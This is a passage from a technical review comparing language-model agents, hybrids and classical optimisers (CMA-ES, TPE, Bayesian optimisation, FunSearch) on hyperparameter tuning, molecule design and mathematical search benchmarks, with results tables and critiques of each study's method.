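The 14-setting agent, by contrast, almost never crashed, but it tried only small variations on what it already had. The number of layers can range from 4 to 24, so a width of 0.035 corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one layer, compared with about four for TPE. The agent's average step from one configuration to the next was also about a seventh as long as TPE's. Redko and colleagues saw the same greedy behaviour on test functions, and here it lasted for nearly 300 trials. A version of Qwen with 0.8 billion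 parameters scored 0.9908, so the larger model brought almost no improvement.

The method with the fewest memory failures had the worst score, and SMAC finished slightly ahead of CMA-ES even though SMAC's runs failed more than twice as often. These results don't fit well with Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that avoiding memory failures matters more than searching widely. An optimiser for this task has to learn which configurations fit in memory and still try very different ones among them.

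### Rewriting the script

Model capability mattered most for code editing. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.9910, no better than the starting script. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, 87% to 94% of trials failed, mostly because of ordinary bugs. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.9814 and 0.9826, and Opus 4.6 did better than both.

Editing code also allows designs that no choice of the 14 settings can produce. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language model working alone edited Karpathy's script in a loop and stalled near 0.977 after about 255 runs. A search that also changed the program, but was guided by a model of the objective, reached 0.934 on the same schedule. Both started from 1.007 on different hardware from the runs in the table, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the improvement is several times larger than any in the table.

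### How Centaur shares the search

Each trial in Centaur works as follows.

1. CMA-ES samples a configuration from its normal distribution.
2. In about 70% of trials, chosen at random, the program uses that configuration unchanged. In the other 30%, it asks the language model for one. The model receives CMA-ES's proposal, the five best configurations so far, the last 20 trials, and the distribution's mean, step size and covariance.
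3. The model keeps the proposal or replaces it. Qwen3.5-27B replaced every proposal it received, and the 0.8-billion-parameter version replaced 95%.
4. The program trains the small model for five minutes and records the score.
5. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result, even if the language model chose the configuration.

Ferreira and colleagues picked CMA-ES because its state is easy to describe in words. The mean is a configuration. The step size is a single number showing whether the search is still wide or has begun to narrow, and the covariance shows which settings tend to change together in good designs. TPE's probability densities would be much harder to describe in a prompt.

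In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a batch size of 61 per device and a total batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model replaced these with short-range attention, which needs less memory, and batch sizes of 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and so suit the hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised settings got the best score of that run so far, but Centaur never tested the original proposal, which might have done as well.

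Over the whole run, the language model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 new best scores. About 7% of its trials set a new best, compared with 10% of CMA-ES's, although the model's trials may also have helped indirectly by changing what CMA-ES learned.

### What the hybrid gained

Centaur with Opus 4.6 had the best mean score, 0.9739. With the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen, Centaur scored 0.9766, which improved on CMA-ES alone, and its runs varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.0008 compared with 0.0036). Ferreira and colleagues write that this tiny model is enough to outperform every classical method, but Centaur's lead over TPE with Qwen is only 0.0002, the same as the gap between TPE and code editing with Opus. The small model seems to have brought CMA-ES up to TPE's level, but there is no good evidence that the combination is better than TPE.

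It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's knowledge. A model with 0.8 billion parameters has far less knowledge than one with 27 billion, yet the two did equally well. Perhaps most of the benefit came from simple conventions, such as rounding batch sizes to powers of two. Occasional large changes might also have helped CMA-ES even if they were random. Random replacements in the same 30% of trials would test this, but the comparison includes CMA-ES only with the model's replacements or with none.

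Ferreira and colleagues varied how often the language model took over. Each figure averages two runs, except those in the 30% row, which average three.

| Share of trials given to the model | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

At 80%, Centaur with the larger Qwen did as badly as the 14-setting agent. CMA-ES still learned from every trial but chose only a fifth of them. Between 10% and 50%, the scores show no clear trend. The best of them come close to Opus's 0.9739, but picking the best of ten averages after the fact overstates their performance.

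### More runs and newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added runs and newer Claude models, and several of the gaps closed. TPE's average improved to 0.9755 with eight runs. Code editing with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9753 over five runs. The 14-setting agent, which had failed with Qwen, averaged 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7. Searching only a tiny region was therefore a weakness of the Qwen models, not of direct prompting in general.

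Centaur with Opus 4.6 stayed ahead, averaging 0.9738 over eight runs. A one-sided test against TPE, one of nine such comparisons, gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The same hybrid did worse than TPE with two other models, averaging 0.9764 with Opus 4.7 and 0.9780 with Sonnet 4.6 over five runs each. That is too few runs to tell whether Opus 4.6 suits the method unusually well or its result was luck.

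All of these results come from one training task, and the models and settings used also limit what the results show about language models in general. Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so it answered without working through the history first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly always beat TPE in the experiments of Chan and Mora Jimenez, reasoned at maximum effort. But those searches lasted only 20 trials instead of about 300, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.

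The 24-hour budget also excluded the time the language models spent answering. Counting it would favour the classical methods, which choose a configuration almost instantly. The effect would be noticeable with five-minute trials and negligible with day-long ones.

An independent test of Centaur was less favourable. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) ran it with Opus 4.8 on three tasks from LCBench, a benchmark for tuning neural networks. The table gives the median regret over ten runs. Quasi-random search spreads its designs evenly over the space and ignores the scores.

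| Dataset | Quasi-random search | Bayesian optimisation | LLAMBO | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 |

Here LLAMBO did better than Bayesian optimisation on two datasets, while Centaur did about as badly as quasi-random search. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur adapts too slowly at the start, because it begins with CMA-ES alone and then consults the model at a fixed rate. They tested Centaur as a competitor to their own system, so they had less reason to tune it. But LLAMBO's recovery is hard to explain without the stronger model, which also used reasoning.

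### Five changes to a working baseline

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks but allowed far fewer trials. It used 30 public machine-learning repositories, from image classifiers to game-playing agents, each first run with a fixed baseline configuration. Every method could then change the hyperparameters five times. To save computation, the baseline and each later trial used about 10% of the original training budget.

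The score for a task compares the improvement with a reference result from the repository or its paper:

score = (final result − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline), limited to between −1 and 1.

In one forecasting task, the baseline error was 0.3408 and the reference error was 0.3140, a gap of 0.0268. A final error of 0.3185 would remove 0.0223 of that gap and score 0.83. A score of 0 means no change from the baseline, and a negative score means the last trial was worse. The references generally come from full training runs, so a score of 1 may be out of reach on some tasks.

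| Method | Mean score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 44% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 46% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 49% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40% |

BOHB is a classical tuner that, like TPE, models where good configurations lie. The stronger language models beat all three classical methods by a wide margin. Ferreira and colleagues found the reverse in April.

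The scoring rule accounts for some of this. Huai and colleagues score the fifth trial even if an earlier one was better. For random search, that trial is a single random draw, which on average beats half of all random configurations. The best of five draws would beat five sixths of them. Someone tuning a real system would keep the best configuration, and classical optimisers are designed for that when they spend a late trial on exploration. A language model that makes small, safe changes to a good configuration loses much less under this rule. Every method had the same baseline, unlike in the main comparison by Rodrigues and colleagues, but the rule stopped the classical methods from falling back on it.

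The language models also received more information than the classical methods. They were given a description of the task, the reference result and the training logs, while the classical methods received only configurations and scores. Five trials also give a classical method very little to learn from, and TPE usually starts with more random draws than that. Huai and colleagues ran the commercial models only once and the others three times, so small differences between the commercial models mean little. The software around the model also affects its score. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.407 to 0.332 when it ran in Anthropic's coding tool instead of the benchmark's own program.

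Still, the results depend on feedback as well as good first guesses. When Huai and colleagues hid the outcome of each change from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, and it did worse in all seven research areas. About two thirds of its gain therefore depended on feedback, though the test can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the logs. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both had their highest average score at the fifth trial, so later changes were still helping. Other models got worse along the way, such as Kimi-2.6, which declined at the fourth change before recovering.

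With the full training budget, Sonnet 4.6 rose to 0.472 and Qwen3-32B to 0.191. Huai and colleagues did not run the classical methods in that setting.

The experiments suggest that the number of trials strongly affects which method performs better. Language models led after five trials in this benchmark and after 20 in the work of Chan and Mora Jimenez. After about 300 trials, the best of them matched TPE. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so finding where the lead disappears would require testing one model across all these budgets.

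### Classical first or model first?

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Better Together, in the Right Order*, found that a search can work well when a classical optimiser goes first and a language model takes over later, even though a language model that leads early seems to belong at the start. They used 105 software-engineering tasks, such as choosing settings for a database or a video encoder. Each task is a table of already measured configurations, and an optimiser is allowed to look up the results of 20 rows.

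The SNAP2 method gives the first ten lookups to EZR, a simple classical learner. EZR keeps a small group of the best rows found so far, then picks the row closest to the average of that group and furthest from the average of the rest. The language model, gpt-oss-120b, receives those ten results and proposes two configurations at a time for the remaining ten lookups. A program matches each proposal to the most similar row not yet looked up.

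Srinivasan and Menzies ran every method 20 times on each task. A method is in the top group on a task if there is no statistically clear difference between its results and the best method's.

| Method | In the top group | Model calls per search | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP2 (EZR, then model) | 85% | 5 | 111 seconds |
| Model alone | 75% | 8 | 158 seconds |
| Model, then classical learner | 74% | 1 | 30 seconds |
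| EZR alone | 71% | 0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Random choice | 49% | 0 | 0.0001 seconds |

The differences in quality are smaller than they appear from these percentages. SNAP2 averaged 75.8 and EZR 73.0 on a scale where 0 is the median row of a table and 100 is the best row.

Srinivasan and Menzies attribute SNAP2's success to the order of its steps. But SNAP2 called the model five times and showed it new results each time, while the model-first method called it once, so the extra calls could account for part of the advantage. Each proposal was also matched to a measured row, so invalid designs didn't count against the model as they would in a real training run.

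Srinivasan and Menzies reversed the order in *What Should an LLM Know?* (November 2026). They allowed 24 lookups, of which the first four were random. The language model wrote rules for the task and proposed four configurations, two that it predicted would do well and two that it predicted would do badly. It then checked each against its rules and revised any that broke one. A classical learner chose the remaining 16 lookups. This method reached the top statistical rank on 44 of 49 datasets.

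The improvement came from having the model check its proposals against the rules it had written. When it wrote rules but skipped this check, or received documentation instead, it did no better than EZR or a plain prompt with a few examples. Checking mattered most on tasks with many settings, where a model can state a sensible rule and then break it in the configuration it writes.

That comparison did not include SNAP2, so it is unclear which order is better. EZR is a sensible first choice when trials are quick, because it takes almost no time to run and comes close to the best method. When trials are slow, the time taken by the language model hardly matters. For example, 20 training runs of five minutes each take 100 minutes, and SNAP2's model calls would add less than two.

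## What changes when the model can write code and call other optimisers?

Letting a language model run code and call a classical optimiser raises scores on many kinds of problem, but makes it harder to tell what the model itself contributes.

### Between two evaluations

Brunzema and colleagues built an agent called Sara and a Bayesian optimisation program, lenz, which the agent controls by typing commands. Between two evaluations the agent can do any of the following, as often as it likes:

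- look up past trials, request the predicted score and uncertainty of any design, or check how well the surrogate predicts scores that lenz held back when fitting it
- change the search, for example by narrowing the range of a setting or switching to another acquisition function
- request a suggested design from the whole space, from a smaller region, or from the neighbourhood of the best design so far.

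Only submitting a design uses up an evaluation, and that design may be the suggested one, an altered version or something else entirely.

Suppose an agent is tuning a neural network, and after eight trials lenz suggests a learning rate of 0.09. A check shows that the surrogate explains only a fifth of the variation in held-out scores. The agent might decide that 0.09 is implausibly high, limit the range to between 0.001 and 0.03, and run lenz again. After 40 trials, the surrogate may predict well enough for the agent to accept lenz's suggestions unchanged.

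An agent that never uses the tools is doing direct prompting, and one that accepts all their suggestions is doing ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Brunzema and colleagues saw early versions of Sara drift towards ordinary Bayesian optimisation, leaving every decision to the surrogate. Sara also sometimes wrote a loop that ran many evaluations without pausing to consider the results. Prompt instructions made these loops less common but did not eliminate them.

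### A benchmark with five kinds of problem

The broadest test of such agents is AgenticBBO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It has 77 tasks in five families.

| Family | Tasks | What a design specifies | Source of the score | Starting + new evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard functions | 24 | A list of numbers | A formula | 20 + 100 |
| Hyperparameters | 25 | Settings of a machine-learning model | Training the model | 5 + 25 |
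| Database tuning | 6 | Settings of a database | A predictor fitted to real measurements | 50 + 200 |
| Chip layout | 12 | Positions of 32 circuit blocks | Estimated wire length | 50 + 200 |
| Molecules | 10 | A molecule written in SMILES | A chemical scoring rule | 50 + 200 |

The main agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It could run Python, look up past results and read a description of the task, though the standard functions came with no names or descriptions. For direct prompting, the same model received the description and past results and answered with a design. Chen and colleagues started all methods from the same scored designs and ran each method twice per task.

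The score of a search is

S = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × F.

F is the quality of the best design at the end. A is the quality of the best design so far, averaged over all the new evaluations. Quality, q, puts the different objectives on a common scale. For most tasks it is 0 at b, the best starting score, and 0.6 at r, the score that Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process reaches by the end of the same budget. Between them it rises in a straight line. For a better score y on a task whose optimum is unknown,

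q = 1 − 0.4 × exp(−1.5 × (y − r) ÷ (r − b)).

If the optimum is known, quality rises linearly from 0.6 at r to 1 at the optimum. The molecule tasks do not use r, so their quality rises steadily from 0 at the best starting molecule to 1 at a fixed upper limit.

Suppose b is 50, r is 70, and the best score after each of four evaluations is 50, 60, 70 and 80. The qualities are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.81, so A is 0.43, F is 0.81 and S is 0.54. A search that reached 80 on its first evaluation and never improved would have an S of 0.81. The formula therefore strongly rewards a good start, which favours methods with prior knowledge.

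| Method | Functions | Hyperparameters | Database | Chip layout | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.840 |
| Direct prompting | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.565 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 | – |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 | – |
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 | – |
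| Graph-GA | – | – | – | – | 0.054 |

The agent beat direct prompting in all five families, by 30% on average, and beat the best numerical method in four. Its lead on chip layout was only 0.017, which is weak evidence with two runs per task. On database tuning it lost clearly to TuRBO and narrowly to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. TuRBO is a local form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a box around the best design, widening the box after successes and shrinking it after failures. Searching locally may help in large spaces, and one of the database tasks has 196 settings.

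The agent's gain over direct prompting is most informative on the standard functions, where the model had no names to draw on. Code is a likely cause, but the agent also worked in one continuous session. Hu and colleagues found that a continuing conversation alone made Opus 5 outperform Bayesian optimisation on disguised functions, so some of the agent's gain may come from remembering its earlier reasoning.

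### When the description gives away the molecule

The agent's largest lead, on molecules, is the weakest evidence that it searches well, because it had information the classical methods lacked. One molecule task is to find a molecule that resembles both camphor and menthol. The agent could read this goal, the structures of camphor and menthol, and the scoring rule, 1 − √(s₁ × s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities to the two targets and lower values are better. The classical methods received only molecules and their scores.

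Maus, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design*, measured how much such a description helps on ten tasks from GuacaMol, the public collection that Chen and colleagues also used. After 10,000 evaluations, their language-model system scored a total of 7.35 out of 10 without descriptions and 8.06 with them. With descriptions, it also solved two of the tasks perfectly in every run. Maus and colleagues left descriptions out of their main comparison because, they write, descriptions make many of the tasks nearly trivial, with near-optimal molecules often appearing within a few hundred evaluations.

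The small budget of 200 evaluations also explains why Graph-GA, a genetic algorithm that edits molecules as graphs of atoms, scored only 0.054. It needs thousands of evaluations to do well, and with 10,000 it came second among the 26 methods that Maus and colleagues compared.

The system that came first, PABLO, contains no surrogate. It divides the search among language models with different jobs:

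1. An explorer sees 20 past molecules, eight of them the best so far and the rest spread across the ranking, and proposes new ones.
2. A planner writes short tactics, such as replacing an unstable chemical group, and sees how often each earlier tactic has succeeded.
3. Workers apply one tactic each to a promising molecule, and stop after three failures in a row.

In the main comparison, PABLO scored 7.44 in total and Graph-GA scored 5.73. More than half of that lead comes from a single task, on which PABLO scored 0.95 and Graph-GA scored 0. Maus and colleagues report that PABLO ranked first on every task, but their table shows an older reinforcement-learning method marginally ahead on one of them, 0.399 to 0.398.

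PABLO gives its models less freedom than the paper's title suggests, because a fixed program decides when each model acts and the models do not write code. The results therefore show that models can search effectively over thousands of evaluations through well-organised prompting. Part of the benefit comes from inventing tactics during the search, since PABLO did somewhat worse when the researchers replaced the planner with ten tactics written in advance.

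PABLO also designed antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. It searched for peptides that a computer model predicted would stop 11 kinds of bacteria growing at low concentrations. The researchers made and tested 20 of the peptides. All 20 were predicted to work well, but several had weak or no measurable effect. Still, for each of the 11 bacteria, at least one peptide worked well. The researchers did not test peptides from competing optimisers, so the evidence that PABLO outperforms those optimisers comes only from the predictions.

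### Do ready-made optimisation tools help?

Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent does better with access to a good surrogate model, using eight tasks with four runs each. One version of the agent could get suggestions from a Gaussian process. The table shows averages over the two tasks in each family.

| Tasks | Bayesian optimisation alone | Agent | Agent with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
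| Standard functions | 0.529 | 0.538 | 0.598 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.373 | 0.599 | 0.561 |
| Database tuning | 0.452 | 0.482 | 0.498 |
| Chip layout | 0.473 | 0.739 | 0.640 |
| All eight | 0.457 | 0.589 | 0.574 |

Suggestions did not raise the mean score. Another version, which could also request predictions and change the search region and acquisition function, had an even lower mean, 0.538. Results varied widely between tasks. On one of the two database tasks, suggestions raised the score from 0.503 to 0.680, but on the other they lowered it from 0.460 to 0.315.

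Agents with the full set of tools still often preferred their own code. They used only Python in 35% of rounds and combined it with the Gaussian process in another 17%. On one chip, an agent fitted a simple linear model to the layouts it had already tested and used it to construct a new one. Unlike this approach, a general-purpose Gaussian process does not model how the blocks relate to each other. The agent's best score rose from 0.551 after the first new evaluation to 0.664 after the fourth.

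Brunzema and colleagues got a more favourable result for surrogates. They compared Sara with a version that could write code but had no access to lenz's predictions or suggestions. On random functions of 4 to 16 variables, the version with the surrogate did clearly better at every size. On simulated chemical reactions and hyperparameter tuning, the two versions ended with similar results, and the one without the surrogate improved faster on two of the tasks.

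In both sets of results, the surrogate helped most on functions whose variables have no meaning, and helped little or did harm where the agent could reason about the problem. Brunzema and colleagues suggest another reason for their own result: each setting in the reactions affects the yield almost independently, so adjusting one at a time works well. The random functions also favoured the surrogate, because the researchers generated them from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that lenz fits.

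### Variable names and expert advice

Chen and colleagues next varied what the agent knew about six tasks in hyperparameter tuning, databases and chip layout. It averaged 0.465 with anonymous variables, 0.595 with their real names and meanings, and 0.569 when the researchers added domain knowledge, such as how two settings interact.

Without variable names, the agent was only slightly ahead of Bayesian optimisation, which averages 0.432 on the same six tasks, so most of the agent's lead depended on knowing what the variables were. But the anonymous version also hid the variables' units and types, so the names alone may not account for the whole gain.

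Extra knowledge helped on two tasks and hurt on two others. The drop in the average score from 0.595 to 0.569 is too small to show that extra knowledge hurts in general. In the experiment with the Gaussian-process tools, the basic agent averaged 0.606 on the same six tasks, which gives an idea of how much these averages vary.

A cleaner experiment used artificial functions of 12 variables, only four of which affected the score. The agent averaged 0.685 without hints and 0.872 when the researchers correctly named the four variables and described the function's general shape. When they named the wrong four but kept the correct description of the shape, it averaged 0.682, about the same as with no hints. This suggests that the agent detected the conflict between the false advice and its results.

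Brunzema and colleagues showed that a description is most useful when the agent can also refine its first guess. Their simulated reactions had six settings, such as temperature and acidity, and they allowed 40 evaluations. The description named the reaction and the type of catalyst and solvent, but gave no recommended values. The table gives the median regret over ten runs, in percentage points of yield.

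| Reaction | Bayesian optimisation | LLAMBO | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 |
| Mizoroki–Heck | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 |
| Grignard | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 |

LLAMBO and Sara both used Claude Opus 4.8 and read the same description. They started equally well, but LLAMBO, which in this version simply proposed the next design from a table of past ones, stopped improving while Sara continued to improve. Bayesian optimisation was not given the description and used much of its budget to find the right region. Textbook chemistry is a good guide to the best settings in these simulators, which favours a language model. For example, the Grignard description mentions dry ether, and the best design contains no water. A real reaction with surprising behaviour would be a harder test.

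### Handing the search to a classical optimiser

An agent can run only the first part of a search. On two standard functions and two hyperparameter tasks, Chen and colleagues let an agent choose about the first third of the designs, then gave the results to a classical method that chose the rest without further model calls.

| Who chose the designs | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Agent, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
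| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent, then local search | 0.533 |
| Agent, then Bayesian optimisation | 0.524 |
| Bayesian optimisation, with settings chosen by the model | 0.516 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |
| Bayesian optimisation throughout | 0.451 |

When TuRBO took over a search the agent had started, it did as well as the agent and far better than it did alone. This agrees with the gene experiments of Edwards and colleagues, where a language model began the search and a specialised network finished it. The scoring formula makes a handover look somewhat safer than it is, because every version keeps the agent's best early design and the early evaluations count towards the score. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation also gained from the agent's start, but somewhat less than TuRBO did, and it finished below the agent. Four tasks are too few to conclude that TuRBO is always the right method to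 hand over to.

Control can also be split, with the agent proposing designs throughout and a program determining when to explore. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, did this for reward functions, the short programs that score a robot's behaviour while it learns. Their agent could read the complete history, including training curves and error messages. After several rounds without improvement, a fixed rule triggered an instruction to abandon the current approach and start a new one. They kept this rule outside the agent because an agent left alone may stay too close to its best design, and its written beliefs don't provide calibrated uncertainty it could use to decide when to explore.

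Access to the full history seems to be useful. In one run of a scripted tree search, 79% of the reward functions tested never appeared in any later prompt, so the model could not learn from them. On ten robot-hand tasks, the agent's reward functions led to a success rate 29.9% higher than the average of the competing methods, though that average is easier to beat than the best competing method.

### Seven models on five tasks

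Chen and colleagues also gave seven language models one task from each family. All the tasks used the budgets above. The table gives each model's scores, their mean, and their mean without the molecule task.

| Model | Function | Hyperparameters | Database | Chip | Molecule | Mean | Without molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.642 | 0.591 | 0.579 |
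| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.552 | 0.572 | 0.299 | 0.673 | 0.823 | 0.584 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.505 | 0.600 | 0.193 | 0.443 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.364 | 0.125 | 0.821 | 0.507 | 0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.411 | 0.526 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 0.823 | 0.434 | 0.337 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.329 | 0.596 | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0.814 | 0.402 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.159 | 0.509 | 0.039 | 0.315 | 0.817 | 0.368 | 0.256 |
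| Gaussian-process reference | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.343 | 0.493 | 0.530 |

Four of the seven models have a higher mean than the Gaussian-process reference. Without the camphor and menthol molecule task, only GPT-6 Astra does, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls just behind the reference. GPT-6 Astra is also the only model that beat the reference on database tuning. It beat the reference on all five tasks, though by only 0.003 on the chip task.

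Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap of 0.007 between the top two models does not show which is better. The larger differences are more credible. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly improved on the starting designs for the database, which had 196 settings to choose. Access to code does not make every recent model a reliable optimiser, and a laboratory that chose a model by its overall reputation could easily get a worse result than a free Gaussian-process program would give.

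### Costs that the budget leaves out

Counting only evaluations is sensible when each one is a week of laboratory work. It flatters agents when evaluations are quick.

Maus and colleagues report that a full PABLO search of 20,000 evaluations processed about 19 million tokens, which would cost around $8 at public prices, and took about 100 hours. That is 18 seconds per evaluation, which is negligible if a chemist then has to make the molecule but slow if a formula can score it in milliseconds. They estimate that the same search would cost $157 with LLAMBO. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve a program that generates the molecules, would cost $0.19 and take an hour, but it found worse molecules.

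Token cost is a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched GPT-6 Astra's mean at a much lower token cost. With GPT-5.5, Sara used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.8 and had lower regret on most problems. But raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort made little difference on the three problems where Brunzema and colleagues tried it.

*InferenceBench* gives agents two hours, including thinking time, and one graphics processor to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. Their setups ran up to 8.08 times faster than a simple baseline. According to the paper, strong results in narrower benchmarks may come from memorised recipes instead of real optimisation.

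### Is the agent optimising or programming?

Without lenz's surrogate, Sara still used recognisable search methods. It tested the corners and centre of the space, adjusted one variable at a time, or fitted a curve to each variable and moved to the point that combined the curves' minima. On one problem it wrote a Gaussian process and a complete Bayesian optimisation loop in Python without a numerical library, then followed the loop's suggestions.

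In such a run, the language model chooses a Gaussian process as a suitable method and writes the code, and the Gaussian process does the numerical search. This is still optimisation, as it would be if a human engineer did the same. But we can learn little from the result about whether the model can infer a good design from scores, the ability that direct prompting tests. If the agent adds nothing beyond choosing a standard method, it should perform about as well as that method. Sara with Opus 4.8 did so on functions without descriptions. Its median regret was 0.0114 on the six-variable Hartmann function, compared with 0.0116 for Bayesian optimisation, and 4.0 on the ten-variable Ackley function, compared with 4.3.

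Chen and colleagues separated the program from the model more directly. They asked the agent to write a reusable optimiser. The agent started from a working Bayesian optimisation program and revised it six times using results on practice tasks. Chen and colleagues then froze the program and ran it on new tasks without a language model. They repeated this process three times for standard functions and three times for hyperparameters.

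| New tasks | Bayesian optimisation | Frozen programs, mean | Frozen programs, range | Live agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard functions | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.484–0.630 | 0.538 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.373 | 0.447 | 0.279–0.532 | 0.599 |

On the anonymous functions, the frozen programs did about as well as the live agent, so keeping the model in the search brought no visible benefit. On hyperparameters, the live agent did much better, presumably because only it could interpret each new task's description. One of the hyperparameter programs scored 0.607 on its practice tasks and 0.279 on the new ones, so programs that an agent tunes on a few problems may transfer badly. Each row covers only two new tasks, and the ranges are wide.

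The agent's lead over every classical method on the full set of 24 standard functions suggests that it can do more than run a known algorithm. It may have adapted its method to each function as the scores came in. It may also have recognised some of the functions, since those in AgenticBBO-Bench come from a collection that researchers have written about for years. Brunzema and colleagues found that the version of Sara without the surrogate could recognise test functions even after they had renamed the variables and moved each optimum. It identified Ackley in all ten runs and Hartmann in four of ten, and improved much faster after doing so.

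On random functions, which a model cannot recognise, the agent that had to write its own tools did clearly worse than the one given a ready-made surrogate. An agent that can program an optimiser therefore does not reliably choose and build a good one during a search. There is still no comparison between an agent with code and the best classical methods on functions that no model can have seen.

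## Does a model do better by writing the search than by proposing the numbers?

A language model can also treat a program as the design, whereas in most of the experiments so far the design was a list of settings, a sequence or a molecule, and code was at most a tool for choosing it. The model writes code that constructs an object or searches for one, an evaluator runs the code and scores the result, and the next prompt includes some of the earlier programs. This method has produced new results on open problems in mathematics, and they are the strongest case for using language models in optimisation.

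### Twenty-six circles in a square

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A design consists of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. A model that lists these numbers has to keep 325 pairs of circles from overlapping, and one wrong digit can make the packing invalid.

A short program can avoid that risk. It can place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid and put the last one in a gap between four of them, where a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits. The total is 2.541. A better program searches for the layout:

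```
repeat until the time runs out:
    place 26 centres at random
    repeat until the total radius stops growing:
        find the best radii for these centres
        move the centres slightly to make more room
    save the packing if it is the best so far
```

Once the centres are fixed, standard linear-programming software can find the best radii exactly, because every rule is a simple inequality, such as r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.3 for two circles whose centres are 0.3 apart. The language model chooses the method but never writes a coordinate. The best programs in the experiments below reach about 2.636.

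*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why writing a search program can work better than proposing objects directly. A call to a language model takes far more compute than testing one object, so it makes sense for each call to produce a program that tests millions. Many good mathematical objects can also be described by short programs, so searching among programs favours regular structures over messy ones that are only slightly better than their neighbours.

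### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are made up of vectors of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors lie on a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three lie on a line, and the goal is to find the largest one.

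FunSearch works as follows.

1. The researchers write an evaluator and a skeleton program. For cap sets, the skeleton takes the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities.
2. A database starts with a trivial function that gives every vector the same priority.
3. FunSearch picks two functions from the database, favouring high-scoring and short ones. It shows them to the model, the worse one first, and asks for the next version.
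4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards code that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid set, and stores the rest with their scores.
5. The database consists of separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from one of the others.

A simple priority function would give the highest scores to vectors that contain no 2. Three vectors on a line must have a position where one has a 0, one a 1 and one a 2, so the vectors without a 2 form a cap set. With eight digits, there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. FunSearch found a function that produces a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any found before. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, and each experiment in the paper used on the order of a million samples from the model.

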